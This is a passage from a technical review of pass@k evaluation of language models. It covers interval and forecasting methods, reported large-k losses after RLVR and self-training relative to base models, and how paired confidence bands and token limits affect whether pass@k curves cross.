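The ranges for n = 64 assume an unlimited supply of similar problems, so that the share of problems with each number of successes is known exactly, but a real test has perhaps a hundred problems. Singh and Singh also derive a cautious interval that is valid for a finite test and uses only the number of problems with no successes. In simulated evaluations of the 8B model on MATH with 16 samples per problem, this interval for pass@1000 typically ran from 58% to 100%. A method that used all of the success counts could give a narrower interval.

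*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) constructs intervals for pass@k from the full counts for a fixed set of problems. Ye considers every distribution of success rates that could plausibly have produced the observed counts, then finds the lowest and highest pass@k values among them. The resulting 95% interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever the number of problems or samples. A common shortcut, which applies the plug-in formula to each problem and resamples the problems, fell short of its stated coverage in 41 of Ye's 135 simulated settings.

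Ye finds that when k is far above n, the data support only a lower bound on pass@k. The upper bound is close to 100% whenever the model leaves some problems unsolved, since each of those may have a small positive success rate. For example, a model that fails a problem 128 times could still have a success rate of 0.023 on it, which would make pass@256 about 0.998 and pass@1024 practically 1. If two models both have unsolved problems, such intervals can't show which has the higher pass@k.

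### Filling the gap with a prior

Bayesian methods combine the counts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each success rate was before sampling. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) propose replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of the success rate. With a uniform prior, c correct answers in n samples give an estimate of (c + 1)/(n + 2). The method also gives intervals that are simple to compute, and evaluators declare one model better only if the two models' intervals don't overlap.

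They tested their method on 11 models and four sets of competition problems. On HMMT 2025, it needed about 44 samples per problem on average before its ranking of the models settled, while pass@k with k of 2, 4 or 8 needed about 70. On the two AIME sets, the pass@k rankings often hadn't settled after 80 samples.

However, the comparison favours Hariri and colleagues' method. The reference ranking came from average accuracy over 80 samples, and they prove that their estimate with a uniform prior always ranks models in the same order as average accuracy. If one model is better at pass@1 and another at pass@8, a correct pass@8 ranking would count as an error. Their method therefore measures pass@1 with its uncertainty and can't detect a loss at large k.

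An evaluator could use a prior over a problem's solve rate to estimate pass@k for k larger than the number of samples, n, but if none of the samples solved the problem, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. After 256 failures, a uniform prior gives an expected pass@1024 of 0.80. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1 and gives 0.55.

### Forecasting from a fitted distribution

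The prior can also come from the other problems in the test. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* assumes that success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b. The number of successes on a problem then follows a beta-binomial distribution. The method chooses the a and b that make the observed counts most likely and forecasts

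pass@k = 1 − ∏ (b + j)/(a + b + j), with j running from 0 to k − 1.

The paper presents this as an improvement on two earlier methods. One fits a straight line to log pass@k against log k, then extends it. Ordinary regression treats the points as independent and equally precise, but they come from the same samples and differ in precision. The trend at small k may also be a poor predictor of the trend at large k. The other method fits a beta distribution to the observed success rates after sorting them into bins of unequal width, which gives too much weight to very low rates.

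The beta-binomial fit also allows a different number of samples for each problem. The paper therefore recommends adaptive sampling, which repeatedly gives the next attempt to the problem that looks hardest, choosing the one with the fewest attempts so far. More samples on easier problems would be wasted because their pass@k at large k is already nearly 1.

For a simpler estimator, the paper derives that the ideal number of samples for each problem is proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)). At k = 100, a problem with p = 0.005 should get about 32 times as many samples as one with p = 0.05.

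In tests with a total budget of 10,000 samples, the combined method's estimates tracked the pass@k measured with 10,000 samples per problem much better than the earlier methods' estimates did. It is unclear how much of the gain came from adaptive sampling, because the experiments on real datasets could not isolate its effect. The clearest evidence for it comes from synthetic datasets, such as one with a single very hard problem and many easy ones.

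Singh and Singh checked the beta-binomial forecast on the *Large Language Monkeys* data, using 64 samples per problem without adaptive sampling. They again assumed unlimited problems, so the errors reflect only the choice of a beta distribution. The reference values here include a slight upward adjustment to the observed rates for problems with no successes, so they differ a little from those in the previous table.

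| Test and model | Forecast of pass@1000 | Reference value | Error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 91.3% | 93.4% | −2.2 |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 95.7% | 97.0% | −1.3 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 100.0% | 99.8% | +0.2 |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 27.7% | 31.9% | −4.2 |

These errors are modest for a forecast of one model's performance. But Yang measured a loss of only about two points for ProRL at k = 128, so errors of this size could create or hide a loss unless they were similar for both models.

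The GSM8K forecast is also worse than it looks. It predicts that 0.001% of problems will remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, which is about 1/200 of the reference value. One problem in that test had a success rate of 0.0013 and all the others had rates above 0.2. A smooth two-parameter curve can't reproduce that pattern.

Fine-tuning can produce a similar pattern when it makes most problems easier for the model and a few almost unsolvable. A beta distribution also puts no probability at exactly p = 0, so its forecast of pass@k always approaches 100% as k grows. In the 100-problem example, where the fine-tuned model can never solve six of the problems, the forecast would eventually exceed the 94% ceiling.

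### A forecast checked by further sampling

Yang also made forecasts with the kind of joint distribution that explained ProRL's crossing. This distribution doesn't have to follow a beta curve or any other particular shape. Yang fitted it to 256 samples per problem on 3,000 problems and recorded the forecasts before drawing more samples to measure the difference curve up to k = 4,096. The five models were trained from the same base model, four with GRPO and one with SFT.

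The forecasts were useful close to k = 256. The forecast crossings for the GRPO models were between k = 196 and k = 321, and the measured crossings were between k = 178 and k = 234. At k = 4,096, two of the five forecasts had the wrong sign. For the GRPO run with groups of four solutions, the forecast of D(4096) was +1.2 points and the measured value was −0.33. For the SFT model, the forecast was −0.3 and the measured value was +0.80.

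Yang's uncertainty intervals indicated this problem. The 90% intervals contained all 45 measured values, which covered five models at nine budgets, but at k = 4,096 they were about six points wide, roughly ten times the size of the differences.

The cause is the resolution limit. A problem with p = 0.001 has a 98% chance of being solved within 4,096 attempts, and one with p = 0.00001 has a 4% chance. With 256 samples, the probability of seeing no successes is 77% for the first and over 99% for the second, so both will most likely appear unsolved. The fit therefore has little data to determine how many of the unsolved problems are of each kind.

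To estimate D(4096), an evaluator therefore has to draw 4,096 samples per problem, but not on every problem. Yang drew 4,096 new samples per model only for the 700 problems on which at least one model had 8 or fewer successes in the initial 256. On the other 2,300, every model was practically certain to succeed within a few hundred attempts, and treating the differences between models as zero beyond k = 256 added an error of less than 0.002 points. Including the initial round, this took about 3.6 million samples per model, compared with 12.3 million for drawing 4,096 on all 3,000 problems.

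## In which fine-tuned models has a loss at large k been reported?

Researchers have reported losses at large k in models trained with RLVR on mathematics, code and visual reasoning, and in a model fine-tuned on its own verified solutions. Most of the losses are a few percentage points, and they don't appear in every model or on every test.

To measure a loss at large k, an evaluator has to draw many samples per problem from both the fine-tuned model and its base model. Outsiders can usually do this only when the developer has published both sets of weights. Yue and colleagues looked for larger models to test and found a problem with each of three candidates. OpenAI's o1 has no publicly accessible base model. Qwen3-235B went through both SFT and RLVR, so comparing it with its pretrained version would not isolate the effect of RLVR. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no public hosting service, and when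 they ran it themselves it produced only about 50 tokens per second, which made measuring pass@k impractical. The public evidence therefore comes almost entirely from open models, most of them with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

*DeepSeekMath* gave the first sign in 2024, reporting that reinforcement learning improved majority voting but not pass@k. This was a lack of improvement rather than a loss, and Yue and colleagues point out that the result came from one instruction-tuned model and two mathematics tests. They also note that Dang and colleagues saw pass@k fall while training a Qwen model of half a billion parameters with reinforcement learning but did not compare the trained model with its base model.

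### The first broad comparison

Yue and colleagues compared RLVR models, many of them published by other groups, with their base models on three kinds of task.

| Task | Base models | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B; Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters; Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2024, AMC23 |
| Code | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct; DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
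| Visual reasoning | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

Most of the mathematics models came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public collection trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems. For mathematics, RLVR started directly from pretrained models, while for code and visual reasoning it started from models that had already had other fine-tuning.

Yue and colleagues gave both models in a pair the same prompt, without worked examples, and sampled from them at a temperature of 0.6. They drew 128 solutions per problem on GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva, and 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC23. The largest k equals the number of samples, which makes the estimate at that k noisy. Their text and tables give no confidence intervals.

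In mathematics, the RLVR models led at small k, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of 272 university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points (roughly 24 problems) at k = 128. Two other RLVR models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, led by nearly 30 points on AIME 2024 at small k, but their base models also overtook them as k increased.

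Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in visual reasoning and in code, including on 279 LiveCodeBench problems. The code results matter because a program is very unlikely to pass every unit test by luck, whereas in mathematics a lucky guess becomes more likely as k grows.

To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the solutions that reached the right answer on problems a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model and the RLVR model each had 25 such problems. The base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of them, and the RLVR model for 23. On AIME 2024, the base model had valid solutions for five of six problems, excluding one unclear case, and the RLVR model for four of six. Lucky guesses therefore explain few of the base model's rare successes, although the AIME 2024 check covered very few problems.

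They also tested whether the RLVR models fell behind only because their samples were less varied. They raised an RLVR model's temperature until its entropy, a measure of how spread out its token probabilities are, matched the base model's at temperature 0.6. On AMC23, this took a temperature of 0.9. The RLVR model's pass@k improved slightly, but the base model stayed ahead at large k.

The largest reasoning model the paper tested in this way was probably Magistral-Medium, whose size its developer, Mistral, has not disclosed. Both this model and the one it was trained from were available through Mistral's paid API. At k = 1, RLVR increased the number of problems solved by about seven on AIME 2024 and eight on AIME 2025. The gap narrowed steadily as k grew, with little or no improvement left at large k, but the paper does not report that the base model overtook Magistral-Medium.

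### Problems that only one model solved

Pass@k gives only the net change, so Yue and colleagues also recorded which problems each model solved at least once. The table converts their percentages into numbers of problems for a SimpleRL-Zoo model and its base model.

| Solved at least once by | AIME 2024, 1,024 attempts | MATH500, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 19 | 462 |
| Only the base model | 4 | 18 |
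| Only the RLVR model | 0 | 5 |
| Neither model | 7 | 15 |

The second row shows locked problems, which, given n samples per problem, the base model solved at least once and the fine-tuned model never solved. MATH500 had 18 locked problems, but the RLVR model also solved five that the base model had missed, so its net loss was 13 problems, or 2.6 percentage points. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, the net loss was four problems, or 13.3 percentage points.

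For code, Yue and colleagues list which problems each model solved in a stretch of about 50 from LiveCodeBench. The base model solved 23 and the RLVR model solved 20. Four problems were solved only by the base model and one only by the RLVR model.

They then gave the base model 1,024 attempts at the five MATH500 problems that only the RLVR model had solved. It solved all five, so the RLVR model's apparent gains were within the base model's reach. They do not report giving the RLVR model the same extra attempts at the 18 problems that only the base model had solved. The RLVR model might have solved some of those too, since 128 failed attempts at a problem are compatible with a success rate of up to about 2%, so it is unclear how many of the 18 losses would have remained.

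### Six algorithms on one base model

The models in the broad comparison differed in their training data and settings, so Yue and colleagues ran a more controlled test by training Qwen2.5-7B themselves with six RLVR algorithms. The algorithms differ mainly in how they set the baseline for a solution's reward and how they choose training samples. The team trained on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and tested on another 821 from the same collection and on MATH500.

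| Model | Pass@1, Omni-MATH training problems | Pass@1, Omni-MATH test problems | Pass@1, MATH500 | Pass@256, Omni-MATH training problems | Pass@256, Omni-MATH test problems | Pass@256, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 10.2 | 34.5 | 67.2 | 69.1 | 96.2 |
| GRPO | 26.1 | 25.1 | 74.4 | 66.3 | 68.3 | 97.2 |
| PPO | 27.2 | 26.8 | 75.2 | 65.8 | 69.2 | 97.2 |
| ReMax | 24.4 | 23.8 | 73.5 | 65.5 | 67.5 | 96.6 |
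| RLOO | 28.6 | 28.1 | 75.0 | 66.4 | 69.2 | 97.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.2 | 28.0 | 75.4 | 67.7 | 69.7 | 96.8 |
| DAPO | 31.4 | 26.5 | 75.6 | 66.1 | 67.0 | 96.4 |

All six algorithms raised pass@1 substantially, but their effect on pass@256 was small and mixed. Five lowered pass@256 on the training problems and three lowered it on the Omni-MATH test problems, while all six raised it on MATH500. Changes in pass@256 ranged from −2.1 to +1.2 points. The 0.1-point changes for PPO and RLOO on the Omni-MATH test each correspond to about one problem.

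These results are weaker than the paper's claim that base models overtake RLVR models on all benchmarks. In their NeurIPS 2025 talk, Yue and colleagues made the more cautious claim that RLVR models do not surpass their base models at large k. Even that does not quite fit the MATH500 results, where all six RLVR models finished slightly ahead of their base models.

The outcome also depends on the training run. On MATH500, the SimpleRL-Zoo model had a net loss of 13 problems at k = 128, but the six models here gained between one and six problems at k = 256. Longer training can reverse such gains, as it did in the GRPO model's later checkpoints on MATH500. Training on more solutions per problem may help. An increase from 8 to 32 slightly improved pass@k at large k, but the base model still eventually overtook the trained model.

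Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, used the same base model and two tests, but trained with GRPO three times from different random seeds. Zhou drew 256 solutions per problem to measure loss at large k, called "pass@k inversion" in the paper. The Omni-MATH scores, averaged over the three runs, were as follows.

| k | Base model | GRPO | D(k), in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | 25.1 | +14.9 |
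| 4 | 22.4 | 36.8 | +14.4 |
| 16 | 39.2 | 49.6 | +10.4 |
| 64 | 57.8 | 60.8 | +3.0 |
| 256 | 69.1 | 68.3 | −0.8 |

The curves cross between k = 64 and k = 256. At k = 256, all three runs scored below the base model, by 0.8, 1.5 and 0.2 points. If we treat the base model's score as exact, the 95% interval for the average difference is about −2.4 to +0.8 points, so the average loss could be zero. On MATH500, average pass@256 rose from 96.2% to 97.2%.

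However, Zhou's study can't count as an independent replication. Its pass@1 and pass@256 scores for the base model and the first GRPO run match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal on both tests. With random sampling, all eight scores are very unlikely to match by chance, especially since Zhou reports 1,000 training updates and the matching GRPO scores from Yue and colleagues come from step 150.

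Zhou also grouped 3,000 problems by the base model's success rate. On those that the base model rarely solved but would probably solve within 256 attempts, GRPO lowered pass@256 by 39 points and locked an average of 654 of them. Another of Zhou's tables lists an average of only 201 locked problems across all difficulty groups. The two counts are incompatible if they refer to the same 3,000 problems, and Zhou does not explain the difference.

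### Qwen3 models with up to 1,024 attempts

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from a newer model family in *CurveRL*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base for 1,000 steps on about 53,000 mathematics problems, with GRPO as one of their comparison methods. For each test problem, they drew 2,048 solutions from the 1.7B models to measure pass@k up to k = 1,024, and 1,024 solutions from the 4B models to measure it up to k = 512.

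GRPO raised pass@1 for both model sizes on all eight tests, except that the smaller model stayed at 1.1% on BeyondAIME. The results at k = 64 were much less uniform.

| Test | 1.7B base | 1.7B GRPO | 4B base | 4B GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 34.6 | 29.3 | 44.3 | 48.6 |
| BeyondAIME | 16.9 | 15.6 | 23.8 | 29.0 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 22.5 | 19.0 |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 18.7 | 14.7 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
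| HMMT, February 2026 | 14.1 | 15.5 | 20.6 | 27.2 |
| BRUMO 2025 | 40.1 | 40.2 | 46.7 | 47.1 |
| MATH-500 | 92.8 | 92.6 | 95.7 | 94.7 |
| Minerva | 56.9 | 57.7 | 61.3 | 58.3 |

GRPO lowered pass@64 on five of the eight tests for the smaller model and on three for the larger one, and raised it on the rest. The largest loss was 5.3 points on AIME 2025, which is fewer than two of its 30 problems, and the tables give no uncertainty estimates. Sun and colleagues report that GRPO fell below the base model to varying degrees at larger k.

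Their estimates at the largest k are probably too low because they drew each group of k results from the recorded ones with replacement, which is equivalent to using the biased plug-in formula. For a problem with one success in 2,048 attempts, that formula gives a pass@1024 of about 0.39, while the unbiased estimator gives 0.50. The bias is negligible at k = 64.

### Training on a model's own solutions or a teacher's

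A loss can also follow fine-tuning without reinforcement learning. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, had Qwen3-4B-Instruct write short programs that transform strings such as names and dates. For each task, the model received two examples of the transformation, and its program also had to work on hidden examples. An interpreter ran each program and checked its output exactly, so verification took almost no compute.

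In each round of self-training, the current model attempted new tasks, and Strozzi used the interpreter to select the programs that worked and SFT to train the next model on them. The starting model was a version of Qwen already fine-tuned for this programming language. After two rounds, Strozzi compared the resulting model with the starting model on two sets of 200 tasks.

| Test | Starting model, k = 8 | After two rounds, k = 8 | Starting model, k = 64 | After two rounds, k = 64 |
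|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 46.0 | 53.0 | 68.0 | 61.5 |
| Hard tasks | 38.0 | 46.0 | 57.5 | 52.5 |

After self-training, the model solved more tasks within 8 attempts, but 13 fewer easy tasks and 10 fewer hard ones within 64. With greedy decoding, it solved 76 easy tasks, up from 51, and 66 hard ones, up from 45. Strozzi measured greedy accuracy instead of pass@1, so 8 is the lowest k at which the experiment shows an improvement in pass@k.

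Strozzi repeated the self-training with four seeds. At k = 64, the starting model solved more tasks than the trained model every time, by 6 to 13 easy tasks and 7 to 15 hard ones, so the loss is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But the pass@64 scores come from a single evaluation seed and have no error bars. All four comparisons also use the same starting model, so a lucky set of samples from that model would have favoured it each time.

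The training solutions in this experiment came only from the model itself. Yue and colleagues instead examined distillation, in which a student model learns by SFT from a stronger model's solutions. They compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from DeepSeek-R1's long solutions, with its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The distilled model's pass@k was clearly higher at every k measured. Oat-Zero-7B, trained from the same base model with RLVR, did not show this gain at large k.

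SFT therefore preceded a loss in one case and a gain in the other. The source of the solutions plausibly explains the difference, because a teacher can supply solutions that the student would almost never write. But the two experiments also differ in task, model and amount of training, and the gain comes from a single distilled model.

### RLVR models without a loss

Some RLVR models beat their base models at every k tested, including AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which Yang measured up to k = 128. Sun and colleagues found others when they changed how much weight each training problem receives. GRPO gives large weights to problems with success rates near 0 or 1. MaxRL favours hard problems by weighting each one by 1/p, where p is its success rate. CurveRL, Sun and colleagues' own method, adjusts the weights to the current distribution of success rates. It gives more weight to problems whose success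 rates are low relative to the others, and to problems whose success rates are common.

At k = 64, the CurveRL models beat their base models on all eight tests at both sizes, and the MaxRL models did so in 15 of the 16 comparisons. On the five main tests, the 4-billion-parameter model's average pass@64 rose from 41.4% to 43.7% with GRPO, 48.7% with MaxRL and 53.4% with CurveRL. In Sun and colleagues' plots of these five tests at both sizes, CurveRL stayed above the base model at every k in nine of the ten. All the methods used the same training problems and the same number of solutions per problem, so RLVR does not inevitably cause the losses seen under GRPO on these models.

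Zhou reports a gain from a different change to GRPO. If the base model failed all eight attempts at a training problem, the method stopped rewarding correct solutions to it and instead penalised the model for moving away from the base model's behaviour on that problem. Average pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test rose to 73.0% from the base model's 69.1%, and all three runs scored higher than the base model. The spread between runs was small, but the result is less secure than that suggests because the scores overlap with the earlier study's.

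According to Strozzi, the ProRL paper reported higher pass@k across the whole range of k after prolonged reinforcement learning on varied tasks, as well as successes on problems the base model had never solved. Yang, however, measured a loss of about two points for ProRL at k = 128.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, argue that the loss depends on what comes before RLVR. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied GRPO to intermediate checkpoints. On GSM8K, GRPO raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When they ran SFT on the same questions before GRPO, pass@32 rose during SFT and then fell slightly during GRPO, while pass@1 kept improving. They conclude that the narrowing seen in other studies arises only when RLVR follows SFT.

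This conclusion conflicts with the mathematics results of Yue and colleagues, who found losses in models that had gone straight from pretraining to RLVR. The difference may be due to k. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, and in Zhou's measurements GRPO still led by three points at k = 64 but had fallen behind by k = 256. Bansal and colleagues also gave the pretrained checkpoints eight worked examples in the prompt and the trained models none, so their comparison does not isolate the effect of training. GRPO also failed to improve some of the earliest checkpoints with certain random seeds, and the main results for these checkpoints include only the successful runs.

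## When is a crossing between two pass@k curves more than noise or an artefact?

Two pass@k curves can cross by chance, because each is estimated from a limited set of problems and samples. The evaluation setup can also create or hide a crossing, for example if one model runs out of tokens more often than the other. Yang developed a test for whether a crossing is due to chance and applied it to public RLVR models under several token limits. The test confirmed crossings in two 1.5-billion-parameter models, but most of the other visible crossings did not pass.

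### Why separate error bars fall short

Researchers who report uncertainty usually draw a separate error bar for each model at each k, which can mislead. For example, on a test of 1,060 competition problems with 128 samples each, DeepScaleR's base model solved 944 problems at least once and DeepScaleR solved 923. Pass@128 was therefore 89.1% for the base model (95% error bar of about ±1.9 points) and 87.1% for DeepScaleR (about ±2.0 points). The bars overlap, so the loss looks like noise.

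But both models attempted the same problems, and an easier set would have raised both scores. The gap depends only on the problems that one model solved and the other didn't. The base model alone solved 33, and DeepScaleR alone solved 12. These counts give a standard error of 0.63 points for the difference, compared with 1.4 points if the two scores are treated as independent. Using the paired estimate of 0.63, the loss is about three standard errors from zero.

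Pairing alone doesn't establish a crossing, which requires a gain at one k and a loss at a larger one. An evaluator who looks for a loss at 128 values of k has many chances to find one by luck, so ordinary 95% intervals are too narrow. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error rate by 128, makes them too wide. Pass@127 and pass@128 come from the same samples and are almost perfectly correlated, so checking both barely raises the chance of a false finding. Error bars across training seeds, as in Zhou's study, don't solve the problem either, because every seed is tested on the same problems and the error bars therefore leave out the variation due to the choice of problems.

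### A band that holds at every k

Yang's method builds one confidence band for the whole difference curve:

1. For each problem i and each k, subtract the base model's estimated pass@k from the fine-tuned model's. Call the result dᵢ(k).
2. Average dᵢ(k) over the m problems to estimate D(k). Divide the standard deviation of dᵢ(k) by √m to get the standard error, SE(k).
3. Draw one random number gᵢ for each problem from a standard normal distribution, and use it at every k to compute a noise curve, N(k) = (1/m) Σ gᵢ(dᵢ(k) − D(k)).
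4. Repeat step 3 thousands of times, recording the largest value of |N(k)|/SE(k) on each curve. Let c be the 95th percentile of these values.
5. Draw the band D(k) ± c × SE(k).

The random numbers simulate the chance in which problems were chosen. A large gᵢ gives problem i extra weight, as if the test had contained more problems like it. Using the same gᵢ at every k keeps the noise at neighbouring values of k correlated, as it is in real data. Separate draws for each k would lose this correlation and make the band too wide.

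In the DeepScaleR example, c is about 2.56, compared with 1.96 for a single k and 3.55 for a Bonferroni correction over 128 values of k. At k = 128, the band runs from −3.6 to −0.4 points. The Bonferroni band would run from −4.2 to +0.3, and because that range includes zero, the loss would go undetected.

A crossing is confirmed if the whole band lies above zero at some k and below zero at a larger k. DeepScaleR's band is above zero up to k = 10 and below zero from k = 61 to k = 128. DeepScaleR therefore first falls behind between k = 11 and k = 61, with 95% confidence.

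Yang also uses a one-sided test of whether the fine-tuned model is worse at any k. A low p-value is evidence of a loss, but not of a crossing, since a model that was worse at every k would also produce a low p-value. In simulations based on ProRL, the test detected the loss 22% of the time, compared with 11% for a Bonferroni correction. The simultaneous bands contained the entire true curve in about 95% of simulated datasets, as intended.

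The method treats the problems as a random sample, so its conclusions apply to a wider population of similar problems. Ye treats the 1,060 problems as fixed and draws conclusions only about them. Using the same counts, Ye confirmed that DeepScaleR increases the number of problems solved at least half the time, but could not confirm a change in pass@256 or pass@1024. This doesn't contradict the crossing, because both values of k exceed the 128 samples available and Ye's interval for the difference ignores the pairing. For k up to the number of samples, Ye recommends paired inference like Yang's.

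### Nine public checkpoints

Yang tested nine public RLVR checkpoints against their base models on 1,000 problems, half from MATH-500 and half from DeepScaleR's training data. Token limits ranged from about 3,000 to 16,000 per solution. Four of the checkpoints came from SimpleRL-Zoo and had been in Yue and colleagues' comparison.

| Checkpoint | Token limit | First k with a negative estimate | p-value for a loss | Crossing confirmed |
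|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 16k | 27 | 0.029 | No |
| ProRL-1.5B | 16k | 56 | 0.20 | No |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, Qwen2.5-7B | 8k | 25 | 0.017 | Only before correction |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, Qwen2.5-14B | 8k | 34 | 0.15 | No |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, Qwen2.5-32B | 8k | 34 | 0.050 | No |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, Llama-3.1-8B | 8k | 74 | 0.41 | No |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8k | None | >0.99 | No |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | 8k | None | >0.99 | No |
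| LUFFY-1.5B | 3k | None | >0.99 | No |

Six of the nine estimated curves cross, but only the 7B SimpleRL-Zoo model meets the band criterion. It does so narrowly, with the upper edge of its band less than 0.1 points below zero.

Even that result is not significant after correction for multiple tests. The more models an evaluator tests, the more likely it is that one of them produces a low p-value by chance. The Holm correction therefore requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 divided by the number of tests. Yang treated the four SimpleRL-Zoo models from the earlier study as one group, where the lowest p-value was 0.017 against a threshold of 0.0125, and the other five models as another, where it was 0.029 against a threshold of 0.01.

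These results don't rule out losses. At k = 128, the estimated losses for the 7B, 14B and 32B SimpleRL-Zoo models were 2.5, 1.7 and 2.1 points, about as large as the loss confirmed for DeepScaleR. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent tests would be, because all three models were tested on the same problems.

The audit used a different set of problems, so it also leaves open whether the original curves from Yue and colleagues were noise. Their published counts allow a rough check. If two models have the same pass@k, a problem that only one of them solves is equally likely to have been solved by either. On MATH500, the base model alone solved 18 problems and the RLVR model alone solved 5. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time. On AIME 2024, the split was 4 to 0, which would occur 12.5% of the time. The base model's lead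 of about 24 problems on Minerva is harder to attribute to chance, because it would be within the usual 95% range only if just one of the models had solved at least about 150 of the 272 problems. But this check considers a single k and can't rule out artefacts.

### How the token limit changes the result

A solution that hits the token limit before reaching an answer counts as wrong. If one model writes longer solutions than the other, the limit lowers its score more. Yang compared DeepScaleR with its base model on the same 1,000 problems at three token limits.

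| Token limit | Truncated, base model | Truncated, DeepScaleR | D(1), in points | D at the largest k | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8k | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 | +0.5 (k = 64) | None |
| 16k | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 | −1.1 (k = 256) | At k = 27, unconfirmed |
| 32k | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 | −1.5 (k = 64) | At k = 15, confirmed |

DeepScaleR's lead over the base model at k = 1 shrank by more than half when both models had 32k tokens instead of 8k. The 8k limit also hid DeepScaleR's loss at large k. For example, if truncation halves the base model's success rate on a hard problem from 0.02 to 0.01, its pass@64 on that problem falls from 73% to 47%.

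The result at 16k also did not replicate when Yang repeated the comparison on 500 new problems with 64 samples each. DeepScaleR stayed ahead at every k.

Truncation can also make a fine-tuned model score below its base model. On two sets of coding problems with an 8k-token limit, the RLVR models DeepScaleR and ProRL beat their base model at k = 1 and showed no confirmed loss at larger k. With a 2k-token limit, the base model ran out of tokens in about 50% of its attempts and the RLVR models in 61% to 82%. Both RLVR models then scored significantly below the base model at every k up to 64.

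Other studies also report large differences in truncation. In *GlyphBench* (2026), reinforcement learning reduced the share of solutions that hit a 32k limit from 22.6% to 6.5%. *Expanding Reasoning Potential in Foundation Model by Learning Diverse Chains of Thought* (2025) reports a larger drop for one model on AIME 2025, from 70.9% of attempts after SFT to 2.2% after reinforcement learning. A pass@k comparison of those two stages would mostly measure how often the model finished its solutions at each stage.

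Raising the token limit doesn't always help. The base model Qwen2.5-1.5B failed to finish 78% of its solutions at 8k tokens and 77% at 32k, with no change in pass@1, because it kept generating text without stopping. The RLVR models trained from it had large leads at every k, which may be partly because they had learned to stop.

Truncation does not always change which problems look hard. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), raising the token limit from 1,024 to 5,120 cut truncation from 9.6% to 3.2%. The sets of hard problems at the two limits had an overlap of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two evaluations at the same limit had an overlap of 0.88, so raising the limit changed the set no more than repeating the evaluation did.

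### A test on 1,060 competition problems

For a cleaner comparison, Yang assembled the 1,060 problems used in the example above, mostly from OlympiadBench and Gaokao-2023-EN. None of the problems appeared in DeepScaleR's training data. Yang decided on the analysis before sampling, set the token limit at 32,768 and drew 128 solutions per problem from four RLVR models and their base models.

| RLVR model | Truncated, base model | Truncated, RLVR model | D(1), in points | D(128), in points | First loss, 95% interval | p-value for a loss |
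|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 7.8% | 0.7% | +7.6 | −2.0 | k = 11 to 61 | 0.0027 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 7.8% | 0.03% | +11.4 | −2.1 | k = 12 to 63 | 0.0022 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2.8% | 0.2% | +5.3 | +0.8 | None confirmed | >0.99 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2.8% | 7.6% | +3.7 | −0.1 | None confirmed | 0.66 |

Both 1.5B models have confirmed crossings, which remain significant after the Holm correction across the four models. Neither 7B model has a confirmed loss. The test was large enough to detect a loss of about two points, so these negative results are informative. The ordinary 95% interval for D(128), calculated from the number of problems that only one model solved, runs from about −0.3 to +1.9 points for AceReason and from −1.3 to +1.1 for Skywork. Skywork also hit the token limit more often than its base model, which would make a loss more likely to appear.

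We can't yet conclude that larger models are immune, because there are only two models of each size, their training differed, and the 7B base model started with a higher pass@1 than the 1.5B base model (74% vs. 60%).

The remaining truncation can't easily explain DeepScaleR's loss, because it mainly lowered the base model's scores. Yang calculated how the results would change if some of the base model's failed, truncated solutions had been correct. If 25% had been, the loss at k = 128 would grow from 2.0 to 10.9 points. The crossing would remain confirmed up to 83%. Beyond that, the evidence for DeepScaleR's gain at small k would disappear, but the loss would remain.

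However, on the 342 problems where neither model hit the token limit, the estimated loss was only 0.3 points and Yang could not confirm a crossing. This subset is a weak test, because it has a third as many problems and they are probably easier than average (difficult problems tend to need longer solutions). Still, the evidence for the crossing comes mainly from problems on which at least one solution ran out of tokens.

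### Controlled runs measured to 4,096 attempts

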